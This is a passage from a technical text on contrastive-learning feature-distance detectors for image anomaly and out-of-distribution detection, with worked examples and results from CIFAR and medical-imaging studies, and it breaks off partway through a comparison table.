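A feature-distance detector scores an image using only its features, without reconstructing it. This avoids the problem of blurry reconstructions, but the score depends entirely on which features the encoder has learned to extract. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels or abnormal images.

The computer makes two randomly altered copies of each normal image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give these two copies similar features and to give copies of different images dissimilar ones. It then freezes the encoder and stores the features of all the normal images. To score a new image, the detector passes it through the encoder and measures how far its features are from the stored ones.

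This training does not require anomalies to lie far from normal images in feature space. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) argue in *SSD* that an encoder that has learned the main content of the normal images will place an image without that content somewhere else. This is an assumption about how the encoder generalises, much like the assumption that a bottleneck will prevent a model from rebuilding a lesion.

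### The contrastive loss

Most versions compare two feature lists a and b by their cosine similarity,

sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Each training step uses a batch of B images, which gives 2B altered copies. Let zᵢ be the features of copy i, and let j be the other copy of the same image. The loss for this pair is

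ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, z_m)/τ) ].

The numerator grows as the two matching copies become more similar. The denominator sums the same quantity over all 2B − 1 other copies in the batch, including the matching one. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero, when copy i is much more similar to its matching copy than to any other copy.

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch contains two images, and copy i has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.6 and 0 to the two copies of the other image. At τ = 0.5 the loss is 0.63, large enough to keep pushing the images apart. At τ = 0.1 the loss is only 0.13, although one copy of the other image is nearly as similar to copy i as its partner is. Almost all the remaining push to separate the images acts on that copy, and the encoder learns little from the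 one with similarity 0.

Sehwag and colleagues found that low temperatures hurt detection. They trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes. The AUROC fell from 0.895 at τ = 0.5 to 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.667 at 0.001. They suggest that a low temperature satisfies the loss too early, before the encoder has learned good features.

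### Choosing the alterations

The encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so if it has to match a bright copy to a dark one, it learns to disregard brightness. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) used random cropping, mirror images, colour changes and conversion to grey as ordinary alterations. It treated each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies, then averaged the AUROC. The average was 0.879 with all four alterations and 0.557 without cropping, probably because the encoder could then match two copies by their overall layout and learn little about the content.

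Stronger alterations, such as turning a photograph upside down, can make it look unlike any normal image. In a method called contrasting shifted instances (CSI), Tack and colleagues treated such copies as different images, so that the loss pushes them away from the original. With quarter-turn rotations, each photograph becomes four separate images, and the encoder still has to match two ordinary altered copies of each.

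The table shows the effect of adding one strong alteration to the ordinary ones. Without any, the AUROC was 0.879.

| Added alteration | Treated as the same image | Treated as a different image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Random noise | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 |
| Blanking out a patch | 0.843 | 0.885 |

Every alteration in the table worked better when the encoder had to separate the altered images from the originals. The rotation result comes from a network that was also trained to predict how far each image had been turned. Contrasting rotated images without that task gave 0.916.

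Tack and colleagues choose an alteration in advance by training an ordinary contrastive encoder and checking how easily its score separates altered images from unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.852. On pictures of textures, which look much the same from any angle, training with rotation made the detector worse and training with noise improved it. By the same reasoning, rotation should suit chest X-rays, which have a standard orientation, better than microscope slides, which have none.

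The choice also depends on the detector's job. A hospital that wants to catch blurred X-rays should not train the encoder to match blurred copies with sharp ones. Training it to match copies that differ slightly in contrast might help the detector tolerate a new scanner, but could also make the detector miss a disease that changes contrast.

### The CSI score

Tack and colleagues score a new image x by

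s(x) = maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where the xₘ are the training images. The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image, and the second is the norm, or length, of the new image's features. A high value means familiar, so the anomaly score is −s(x). If two images both have a nearest similarity of 0.9 but their features have lengths of 10 and 4, their values are 9 and 3.6, and the second image counts as less familiar.

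The score includes the norm because Tack and colleagues found that contrastive training tends to give familiar images longer features, even though the loss uses only angles. However, Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that the norm did not help separate normal images from anomalies when the features came from a network trained to classify photographs.

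The full CSI detector scores all four rotations of the new image, comparing each with training images rotated the same way. It adds the output of the rotation predictor, which should be less certain about unfamiliar content, and averages the results over random alterations. This takes several passes through the network for every image.

### Cosine, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

Cosine distance, 1 − sim(a, b), is a natural choice after contrastive training because the loss uses the same similarity. But it treats every direction in feature space alike, although normal images may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another.

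The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how much the normal features vary and how they vary together, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where normal images vary a lot. The same distance can also detect unusual autoencoder codes.

Suppose the features consist of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, that vary independently. The normal features are centred at (0,0), with variances of 4 for z₁ and 0.25 for z₂. The Mahalanobis distance from the centre is then √(z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25).

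| New image's features | Plain distance from the centre | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |

Plain distance ranks (3,0) as more abnormal than (0,1.5). But normal images often differ by 3 in the first number, so (3,0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, while (0,1.5) is 3 standard deviations away. The Mahalanobis distance therefore reverses the ranking.

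Sehwag and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 along one direction of feature space at a time. The directions in which normal images varied most were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart, yet these directions dominate the plain distance.

The Mahalanobis distance has two main weaknesses. Features often contain thousands of numbers, and with fewer images than numbers, the estimate of Σ is unreliable without a correction, such as shrinking it towards a simpler matrix. The distance also treats the normal set as a single cloud around one centre, even when the images form separate groups. Suppose six normal images have the one-number features 0, 0.1, 0.2, 9.8, 9.9 and 10. An image at 5 is far from all six, but it lies at their average and so has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, while the normal image at 0 has a distance of about 1.

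A nearest-neighbour distance would put the image at 5 well away from the normal set, because the closest normal image is 4.8 away. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale all features to length 1 and use the distance to the k-th closest stored feature,

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Scoring an image by the Euclidean distance from its feature vector to the k-th nearest neighbour in the normal set requires no assumption about the shape of that set. For features of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 sim(a, b), so cosine distance gives the same ranking.

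A larger k reduces the effect of abnormal images included in the normal set by mistake. If the set contains one tumour scan, a similar tumour will score close to zero at k = 1. At k = 5, a single such scan makes little difference, although five similar ones would. But a large k can raise the scores of healthy scans with rare features, which have few close neighbours.

Even correctly labelled normal images can cause a detector to miss unfamiliar ones if their features are extreme. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that such features could lie closer to near-OOD photographs than to familiar ones. They limited each number in the stored features to a range around its average, which improved nearest-neighbour detection of near-OOD images without harming far-OOD detection.

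Comparing a new image with every stored feature takes time, so Reiss and Hoshen tested replacing the stored features with the centres of groups of similar features. With 100 centres, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.970, compared with 0.972 for the full set.

### SSD and training with labels

SSD (self-supervised outlier detection) combines ordinary contrastive training with the squared Mahalanobis distance. Sehwag and colleagues considered dividing the normal features into several clusters and using the distance to the nearest one. More clusters helped with features from the network's earlier layers but not with those from its last block. Because the last block's features gave the best detection, they used a single cluster.

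SSD avoids the reversal that affects many reconstruction and likelihood models on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal set, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.996, while an autoencoder scored 0.025. SSD's AUROC was lower when the foreign images resembled the normal ones: 0.906 with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as foreign, and 0.696 with the two sets swapped.

If the normal set has labels, supervised contrastive training can use them. The encoder then treats all images with the same label as matches, instead of only the two copies of one image. It no longer pushes apart images of the same class, so each class can form a compact group. If the detector protects a diagnostic model, the labels may already exist.

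SSD+, the labelled version, raised the average AUROC over four pairs of datasets from 0.887 to 0.924. Part of this gain came from using a classifier's confidence as the score instead of a distance. With CIFAR-100 as the normal set and CIFAR-10 as foreign, the Mahalanobis distance on the new features reached 0.721, while the reported 0.783 came from the confidence of a classifier trained on those features.

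Recent methods that use class labels represent each class by several typical feature lists, called prototypes. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that giving every class the same number of prototypes can leave those of different classes, such as leopards and tigers, in almost the same place. They choose the number separately for each class and adjust the Mahalanobis distance according to how compact and well separated the class's prototypes are.

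### Contrastive training followed by a one-class model

When all the training images are normal, the contrastive loss still pushes them apart, even if they are all healthy chest X-rays. With a large batch, the loss is lowest when the features are spread evenly over a sphere. An anomaly then has normal images close by wherever it lands, so it can't be detected by distance.

Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*. They obtained the best detection with batches of only 32 images, although larger batches usually help when training classifiers. Like CSI, they treated rotated copies as different images, but they did so to make the copies occupy part of the sphere and leave the upright images in a smaller region.

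One experiment supports this explanation. Treating an image and its mirror image as different raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.890 to 0.907. A mirrored photograph of a dog still looks like a normal photograph of a dog, so the benefit is unlikely to come from practice at recognising anomalies.

After training the encoder, Sohn and colleagues fit a separate one-class model to the normal features. One choice is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each stored feature and adds them up:

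p̂(z) ∝ Σᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²).

The constant γ sets the width of the bumps, and the anomaly score is −log p̂(z). An image close to many normal ones gets a low score. The other choice, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around most of the normal features. On CIFAR-10, after training with rotated copies, the two performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.924 and 0.925.

Sohn and colleagues added up to 10% anomalies to the training images. Detection got worse when they used this mixture for both stages. But when they fitted the second stage to as few as 50 images known to be normal, the anomalies in the first stage improved the contrastive features, because the encoder had learned to distinguish them. A hospital with an unsorted archive might therefore train the encoder on all of it and have experts check only a small reference set for the second stage. The experiment used photographs,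 so it would need to be repeated on scans.

Researchers disagree about which features to store. During contrastive training, a small network called a projection head usually processes the encoder's output before the loss is computed. Sohn and colleagues got better results from the features before this head, because those after it had become too specialised in matching copies. *TRACE* (2026), which detects anomalies in graphs rather than images, scores the features after the head, on the grounds that the loss shapes those directly. CSI also uses the features after the head. For Sohn and colleagues' method, the features before the head are the better starting point, because the evidence for them comes directly from experiments on images.

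### Mean-shifted loss for pretrained features

Hospitals with few normal images may prefer to start from a network already trained on everyday photographs. Reiss and Hoshen found that ordinary contrastive training quickly damages the pretrained network's features. The network initially places normal images close together, so the loss mainly spreads them over the whole sphere instead of matching altered copies of the same image.

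Their mean-shifted contrastive loss measures angles from the centre of the normal features instead of from the origin. Let φ(x) be the features of image x. Before training, they scale the features of every normal image to length 1 and average them to get the centre c. The loss then has the same form as before, but uses

z̃(x) = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − c.

Suppose two normal images have features of length 1, one 10 degrees above the horizontal axis and one 10 degrees below it. Their coordinates are about (0.985, 0.174) and (0.985, −0.174), and their cosine similarity is 0.94. The ordinary loss would push them far apart. Subtracting their centre, (0.985, 0), gives (0, 0.174) and (0, −0.174), which already point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1, so training can focus on matching the altered copies.

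Reiss and Hoshen score a new image by adding up its cosine distances to the two nearest normal images. On CIFAR-10, this gave an AUROC of 0.972 after they fine-tuned pretrained features with a new contrastive loss. The pretrained features reached 0.958 with a cosine distance and no fine-tuning, so the new loss added only 0.014. When training started from scratch, the loss had no advantage over ordinary contrastive losses, because the centre of random features carries little information.

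Pretraining helped most when normal images were scarce. With 200 CIFAR-10 photographs for training, the pretrained mean-shifted method reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.813 for CSI, which started from scratch. These photographs of animals and vehicles are an easy case because the network was pretrained on similar pictures. Photographs of manufacturing defects are less like its pretraining data, and on those the mean-shifted method reached 0.872 and CSI 0.636. Training for too long still made the features collapse towards one another, so Reiss and Hoshen stopped after 25 rounds.

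### Medical versions

Lüth, Zimmerer and colleagues (2023) applied the two-stage approach to medical scans in *CRADL*. They trained a contrastive encoder and modelled the distribution of normal scans in its feature space. They wanted to make the detector less sensitive to the low-level image detail that can dominate a likelihood. In tests on three datasets, these features were better for detecting anomalies than features from generative models such as variational autoencoders.

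*Constrained Contrastive Distribution Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localisation* (Tian et al., 2021) adapts the training more extensively. It pretrains an encoder on normal medical images, with image alterations and added constraints meant to suit anomaly detection, then builds an anomaly classifier on the encoder. To locate a lesion, it applies the classifier to small regions around each point in the image. The training images can also be cropped into patches so that the encoder learns what normal tissue looks like at the scale of a lesion.

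On Hyper-Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, this pretraining raised the AUROC of one existing detector from 0.939 to 0.972. However, Cai and colleagues reached 0.995 on it with a plain autoencoder and concluded that the dataset is too easy for comparing methods.

*Pediatric Otoscopy Video Screening with Shift Contrastive Anomaly Detection* (2021) applied the mean-shifted loss to videos of children's ears, but normal and abnormal images still had similar features after training.

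### Combining contrastive scores

A single encoder can produce several scores. CSI produces twelve, because it measures similarity, norm and rotation prediction at each of four rotations. It rescales and adds them using a rule its designers chose for convenience. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) replaces this rule with a statistical test.

The method first converts each of the twelve familiarity scores to a z-value by comparing it with the training images' scores, which puts all twelve on one scale. If only 0.13% of the training images have a lower score than the new image, its z-value is −3, the point on a standard bell curve with 0.13% of the area below it. Each z-value then adds to the anomaly score, with the sign reversed here so that a high score means unfamiliar. In the paper's setting, a z-value below −0.25 adds z²/2, and any other z-value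 adds −0.25z − 0.03.

Squaring the low values keeps a reassuring score from cancelling a strong warning. If two scores have z-values of −3 and 2 for one image, and −0.5 and −0.5 for another, adding them gives −1 for both images. The test gives 4.5 − 0.53 = 3.97 for the first image and 0.25 for the second.

The gain depended on the data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new rule raised the average detection rate from 75.0% to 84.7% with house numbers as the normal set, but only from 80.4% to 81.6% with CIFAR-10. The rule cannot add information that all twelve scores lack, and it made even less difference in a harder test, where nine CIFAR-10 classes were normal and the tenth was the anomaly. The average AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.742. This test is closer to finding an unseen disease among familiar ones.

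*CORE* (2026) combines only two scores, a classifier's confidence and a cosine score from the part of the features that the classifier does not use. It standardises both on the training data and adds them. Either score is meant to be able to flag an image, but because the two are added, one that strongly indicates a familiar image can still outweigh one that indicates an unfamiliar image. The method also needs a trained classifier, so it is better suited to protecting a diagnostic model than to finding disease after training on healthy images alone.

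*NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) combines contrastive, reconstruction and classification scores to find anomalies in time series. The ordinary contrastive loss would make an input's score depend on the other inputs in its batch, so the method compares only altered copies of the same input.

Adding more scores can make a detector worse. When Reehorst and Schniter expanded a labelled version of their detector to 24 scores, its average AUROC in the nine-class test fell from 0.845 to 0.824 because the added scores were much weaker than the original ones. They could see this only by testing on anomalies, so a hospital with only normal images would have no direct way to tell which scores to leave out.

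## When feature distance misses or misjudges an input

A feature-distance detector misses an anomaly when the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a normal image. It raises a false alarm when an ordinary image has unusual features for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Either error can come from how the encoder was trained, which layer supplies the features, or which distance measure is used.

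### Ignoring what a disease changes

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore certain changes. If f(x) denotes the features of an image x, an encoder that perfectly ignores a change T gives f(T(x)) = f(x) for every image. If a disease alters a healthy image in exactly this way, the diseased and healthy images have the same features, so cosine, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance all give them the same score.

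In the two-pixel example, where both pixels of a normal image are equally bright, an encoder could ignore brightness by dividing each image by its length. The images (1,1) and (100,100) both become (0.71, 0.71), so the detector accepts (100,100) even though it is far brighter than any normal image. The detector can still flag (3,1), which becomes (0.95, 0.32).

In practice, encoders ignore changes only approximately, and the risky changes are often the ones that make training work. On CIFAR-10, Tack and colleagues found that leaving out random colour changes lowered the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.788, and leaving out conversion to grey lowered it to 0.784. Colour is a poor guide to whether a photograph shows a dog or a truck, so an encoder loses little by ignoring it. But an inflamed bowel differs from a healthy one partly in its redness, and *Constrained Contrastive Distribution Learning for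 Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localisation* used the same kinds of colour change on bowel images.

Cropping carries a similar risk. If one copy of a chest X-ray includes the top of a lung and the other does not, matching them teaches the encoder to give little weight to anything that appears in only one copy, possibly including a small nodule.

Treating an altered copy as a different image has the opposite effect, because the encoder has to detect the change. *Constrained Contrastive Distribution Learning* compared rotation, shuffled patches, blanked-out patches and noise as the alteration. Shuffling worked best on images from inside the digestive tract, and rotation worked best on photographs of the retina. A retinal photograph has a fixed layout, but an endoscope can view the bowel from any angle, so a rotated endoscopic image still looks ordinary. Tissue slides also have no fixed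 orientation, so treating rotated copies as different would push apart images that are equally normal.

The result for shuffling may have little to do with disease. Cai and colleagues noticed that normal images in the digestive-tract dataset have a green thumbnail in the lower left corner, while most abnormal ones have a black thumbnail or none. Shuffling moves the thumbnail, so an encoder that learns to recognise shuffled images may become sensitive to that corner. The same doubt applies to the gains from the rest of the training. Ordinary contrastive pretraining gave an AUROC of 0.913. Training the encoder to separate strongly altered copies raised it to 0.937, and also training it to identify the alteration raised it to 0.964.

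A hospital without abnormal images cannot choose image alterations by testing how well they help detect anomalies. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead uses a validation loss designed for cases where the proportion of anomalies is unknown. Changing the number of altered copies in each calculation from 64 to 512 made little difference on eight detection tasks.

### Normal images spread too far apart

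The contrastive loss also pushes normal images apart, which leaves less empty space where an anomaly could stand out. Suppose the features lie on a circle, with eight normal images spaced 45 degrees apart. An anomaly anywhere on the circle is then at most 22.5 degrees from a normal image, closer than the normal images are to each other. If the eight images instead span a 20-degree arc, an anomaly can be as far as 170 degrees from the nearest one. Real features have hundreds of dimensions and far more empty space, so the effect is less extreme.

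Reiss and Hoshen measured how spread out the features were while fine-tuning a pretrained network on photographs of aeroplanes. Standard contrastive training lowered the average similarity between different photographs towards zero, but it did not make altered copies of the same photograph more similar. The features became less compact but no more useful for recognising content. Changing the temperature did not fix this.

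The explanation is an intuitive argument rather than a proof. When the standard loss widens the angle between two normal images, it also moves them away from the centre of the normal features. The mean-shifted loss lets the images move around that centre without moving away from it. In a test with birds as the normal class, normal and abnormal images overlapped in their angular distance from the centre after standard training, but not after mean-shifted training.

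With one CIFAR-10 class as normal at a time, scaling the pretrained features to length 1 added 0.033 to the AUROC, and the new loss added only another 0.014. The loss helped more when nine classes were normal and the tenth was the anomaly, raising the AUROC from 0.804 to 0.853.

Spreading features apart does less harm to an encoder trained from scratch, because its initial random features have no useful structure to lose. CSI and SSD use the standard form of contrastive loss and still detect many unfamiliar photographs.

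### Collapse during fine-tuning

Training can also make features too compact. The centre loss, ‖φ(x) − c‖², pulls the features φ(x) of every normal image towards a fixed centre c. The loss reaches its minimum of zero if the network outputs c for every image. A tumour scan then has the same features as a healthy one, and the AUROC is 0.5.

The contrastive loss penalises giving every image the same features. If all the copies in a batch of 64 images have identical features, the loss is log 127, or about 4.8. At a temperature of 0.25, it falls to about 1.2 if copies of the same image have identical features and those of different images are at right angles. Contrastive fine-tuning can still destroy useful pretrained features without merging all images into a single point, and Reiss and Hoshen also call this decline "catastrophic collapse".

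On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell very quickly as fine-tuning continued with the standard contrastive loss. With the centre loss, it rose at first but declined after a few rounds, and a penalty for changing important weights only delayed the decline. The mean-shifted loss gave a higher AUROC throughout, and the decline was much slower.

### Medical images before and after fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues tested mean-shifted fine-tuning on medical images. They started with a ResNet18 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives the AUROC using the network's features before and after fine-tuning on each dataset's normal images.

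| Dataset | Original features | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-ray | 0.870 | 0.891 | +0.021 |
| VinDr-CXR chest X-ray | 0.674 | 0.632 | −0.042 |
| Brain Tumor MRI | 0.972 | 0.973 | +0.001 |
| LAG retinal photographs (glaucoma) | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
| ISIC2018 skin images | 0.717 | 0.742 | +0.025 |
| Camelyon16 tissue | 0.732 | 0.580 | −0.152 |
| BraTS2021 MRI | 0.728 | 0.625 | −0.103 |

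The average fell from 0.785 to 0.746 after fine-tuning. Some datasets improved slightly, but the losses on tissue and BraTS2021 were several times larger than the biggest gain and much larger than the variation between repeated runs. A hospital should therefore keep the original features as a baseline and not assume that adapting them to its own images will help.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about contrastive learning in general, because it covers only one way of fine-tuning pretrained features and no encoder trained contrastively from scratch. Cai and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features, whereas Reiss and Hoshen designed their method for cosine distance to the nearest normal images. A different score might have changed the results.

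A lower AUROC also doesn't prove that the features collapsed. The original training recipe trains the encoder to match blurred copies of an image with sharp ones, and coloured copies with grey ones. If the medical tests used the same recipe, the encoder may have learned to ignore the fine detail that distinguishes tumour cells.

PANDA, another method in the same comparison, fine-tuned a larger network with the centre loss and a penalty for changing important weights. Its AUROC rose on four datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on two, and no change exceeded 0.03. Fine-tuning therefore need not lower AUROC much, although the two loss functions can't be compared directly because the networks differed.

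### Anomalies that stay close to normal images

Near-OOD images are hard to detect because they share most of their content with normal ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The features it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs.

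A contrastive encoder has to distinguish individual images, so it should keep more information, but unfamiliar images that resemble the normal set are still harder to detect. With unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal set, the CSI detector of Tack and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.998 on house numbers but only 0.793 on blends of CIFAR-10 photographs.

Feature distance can also miss small lesions, because detectors often average each feature over the whole image. Suppose a feature map has 7 × 7 positions, and a lesion raises the value at one position by 5. The average rises by only 5/49, or about 0.1. If the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 among healthy people, the lesion moves it by half a standard deviation, which is too small a shift to stand out. Scoring each position separately would preserve the full change of 5.

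When Liu and colleagues limited extreme values in the stored features, the share of near-OOD photographs that passed as familiar fell by 5.65 percentage points. However, limiting these values cannot separate images if the encoder gives them the same features.

### The best layer depends on the anomaly

Many detectors take their features from the network's last hidden layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that this can be a poor choice. They measured the Mahalanobis distance after every step of the network, using chest X-ray classifiers rather than contrastive encoders.

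In a test with grey squares pasted onto X-rays at random positions, larger squares were easier to detect, and earlier network layers detected the squares better than the last layer did. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. When the layers were combined, the weights that worked best for one shape made the other harder to detect.

They then tested two real changes. In one, the classifier learned to recognise fluid around the lungs from X-rays that showed no medical devices, and the unfamiliar images showed pacemakers. In the other, it learned from men's X-rays, and the unfamiliar images were of women. The table gives the AUROC for two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16.

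| Unfamiliar images | Network | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women's X-rays | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women's X-rays | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

A classifier's last layer mainly has to contain the information that separates its diagnoses, so it may lose the outline of an unfamiliar object. Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify the best layer for detection only by testing on the unfamiliar images. In ResNet18, the best layer came after step 51 for pacemakers and after step 44 for women's X-rays.

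To solve this, they divided the network into four parts and ran a separate detector on each, flagging an image if any of the four flagged it. On the two tasks together, this raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar images, from 68.1% for the best weighted combination to 71.4%. They chose the thresholds using both kinds of unfamiliar image, so 71.4% is an upper limit. Using more detectors also creates more chances for a false alarm. If four independent detectors each flag 5% of ordinary images, together they flag 18.5%.

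### False alarms on valid images

The pacemaker study counted flagging women's X-rays as a success, but in a clinic those flags could be false alarms. If the classifier is as accurate on women's X-rays as on men's, a more sensitive detector only leads to more unnecessary reviews of women's X-rays. The same can happen to any group that is rare in the normal set.

Image processing can also make valid images look unfamiliar. Tack and colleagues found that faulty resizing had left traces in two common test sets of unfamiliar photographs. When they resized the photographs properly, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on one set and from 0.976 to 0.933 on the other, because the detector had been responding partly to those traces. Similarly, if a hospital changes how it exports scans, a detector could start flagging scans of healthy patients.

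An unfamiliar mark is most worrying if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2024) tested whether feature distance can identify such errors. Classifiers were trained on skin images without rulers and breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested on 250 skin images with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. For ResNet18, the table gives the AUROC for finding the marked images and for finding wrong diagnoses.

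| Images | Score | Finding marked images | Finding wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Classifier confidence | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Skin | Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Breast ultrasound | Classifier confidence | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Breast ultrasound | Mahalanobis distance | 0.771 | 0.527 |

Mahalanobis distance was much better at finding the marks, but on ultrasound it was barely better than guessing at finding diagnostic errors. To see how the marks affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered each mark in all 478 images with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. They found that a mark could make a classifier more confident, which helps explain why low confidence was a poor sign that an image contained a mark. Some diagnoses were correct only when the mark was present.

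The researchers then discarded the diagnoses with the worst scores. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance left fewer marked images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than the full set, even for unmarked images. Filtering by confidence improved accuracy but left about the same proportion of marked images, and a larger share of the diagnoses for those images were correct only because of the mark. Using both filters gave the most trustworthy results but discarded more diagnoses.

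### Does feature distance answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that such failures occur because feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, while the detector is meant to decide whether the input comes from a different distribution. The detector can therefore miss an unfamiliar image with ordinary features or flag a familiar image with unusual ones.

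One study measured how much features overlap by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar photographs, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. It treated the remaining errors as unavoidable for any feature-based method. On a difficult set of unseen object classes, this error was still more than 5% with the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on internet-scale data. This figure may overstate the unavoidable error, because a method with a curved boundary could separate some images that a linear classifier cannot.

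Irrelevant feature differences can also obscure useful ones. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Fitting the normal features more accurately did not help. In one experiment, detection improved steadily as the researchers replaced the measured covariance with one that gives every direction equal weight.

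The underlying difficulty is that normal images supply only half of the necessary information. If p+(x) is the density of normal images and p−(x) that of anomalies, the odds that x is an anomaly are proportional to

p−(x) / p+(x).

Training on normal images can estimate p+(x), the distribution of familiar inputs, but not p−(x), the distribution of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring inputs by their distance from 0, the true centre of the familiar inputs, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring them by their distance from a point far to the left describes the familiar inputs very badly, but it gives an AUROC of 0.921 because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie.

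But the better score depends on knowing where the anomalies will be. If they were centred on −2 instead, the same ranking would have an AUROC of 0.079, while distance from 0 would still give 0.855. Any detector trained only on normal images has to assume something about p−(x). If anomalies are equally likely anywhere in the feature space, p−(x) is constant, and ranking images by how rare they are among normal ones is the best choice. This is a reasonable defence of feature distance for a hospital that does not know which anomaly will come next.

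The defence of feature distance still depends on the encoder, because no distance can separate a dog from a cat if the encoder gives both the same features. Most of the evidence against feature distance comes from classifiers, whose training does little to encourage features beyond those needed to predict their labels. Better encoders can reduce the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. By their argument, a small feature distance doesn't prove that an image is familiar, though a hospital could still use the distance for kinds of anomaly on which it has tested the method.

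Training on example anomalies would supply some of the missing information about p−(x), but only for anomalies similar to the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice.

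## Choosing a method from the medical comparisons

Researchers usually test disease detection and the rejection of foreign inputs in separate studies, and results on one are a poor guide to results on the other. In tests of disease detection, the detector learns from normal images alone and must rank diseased images above normal ones. In tests of foreign inputs, there is usually already a diagnostic classifier, and the detector must pick out images unlike those the classifier was trained on.

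### Thirty detectors on seven datasets

*MedIAnomaly* is the most useful comparison for disease detection because Cai and colleagues tried to keep everything except the method the same. Earlier studies had used different networks and training tricks, which can affect results as much as the method does. On one set of retinal scans, an earlier paper reported an AUROC of 0.830 for a plain autoencoder. Cai and colleagues' own plain autoencoder reached 0.964, higher than the published results of four of the six more elaborate detectors they list for that set.

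Nearly all the methods that rebuild pixels used the same small autoencoder. Methods that learn from artificial anomalies or pretrained features mostly used a ResNet18 network and 224 × 224 pixel images. Diffusion models, f-AnoGAN and the denoising autoencoder kept their own networks, so their results may partly reflect the network rather than the method.

Each dataset had between 1,000 and 6,705 normal images for training and at least 1,200 images for testing. Cai and colleagues set aside no abnormal images for choosing between models, because a hospital that trains on normal images would have none. They repeated their experiments with three random seeds. In the skin dataset, the normal images show ordinary moles, and the abnormal images show six other kinds of skin lesion. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the methods on three of the datasets.

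| Method | Chest X-ray (RSNA) | Brain Tumor MRI | Skin (ISIC2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| Autoencoder with perceptual loss | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.684 |
| AE-U | 0.865 | 0.944 | 0.701 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.808 | 0.844 | 0.739 |
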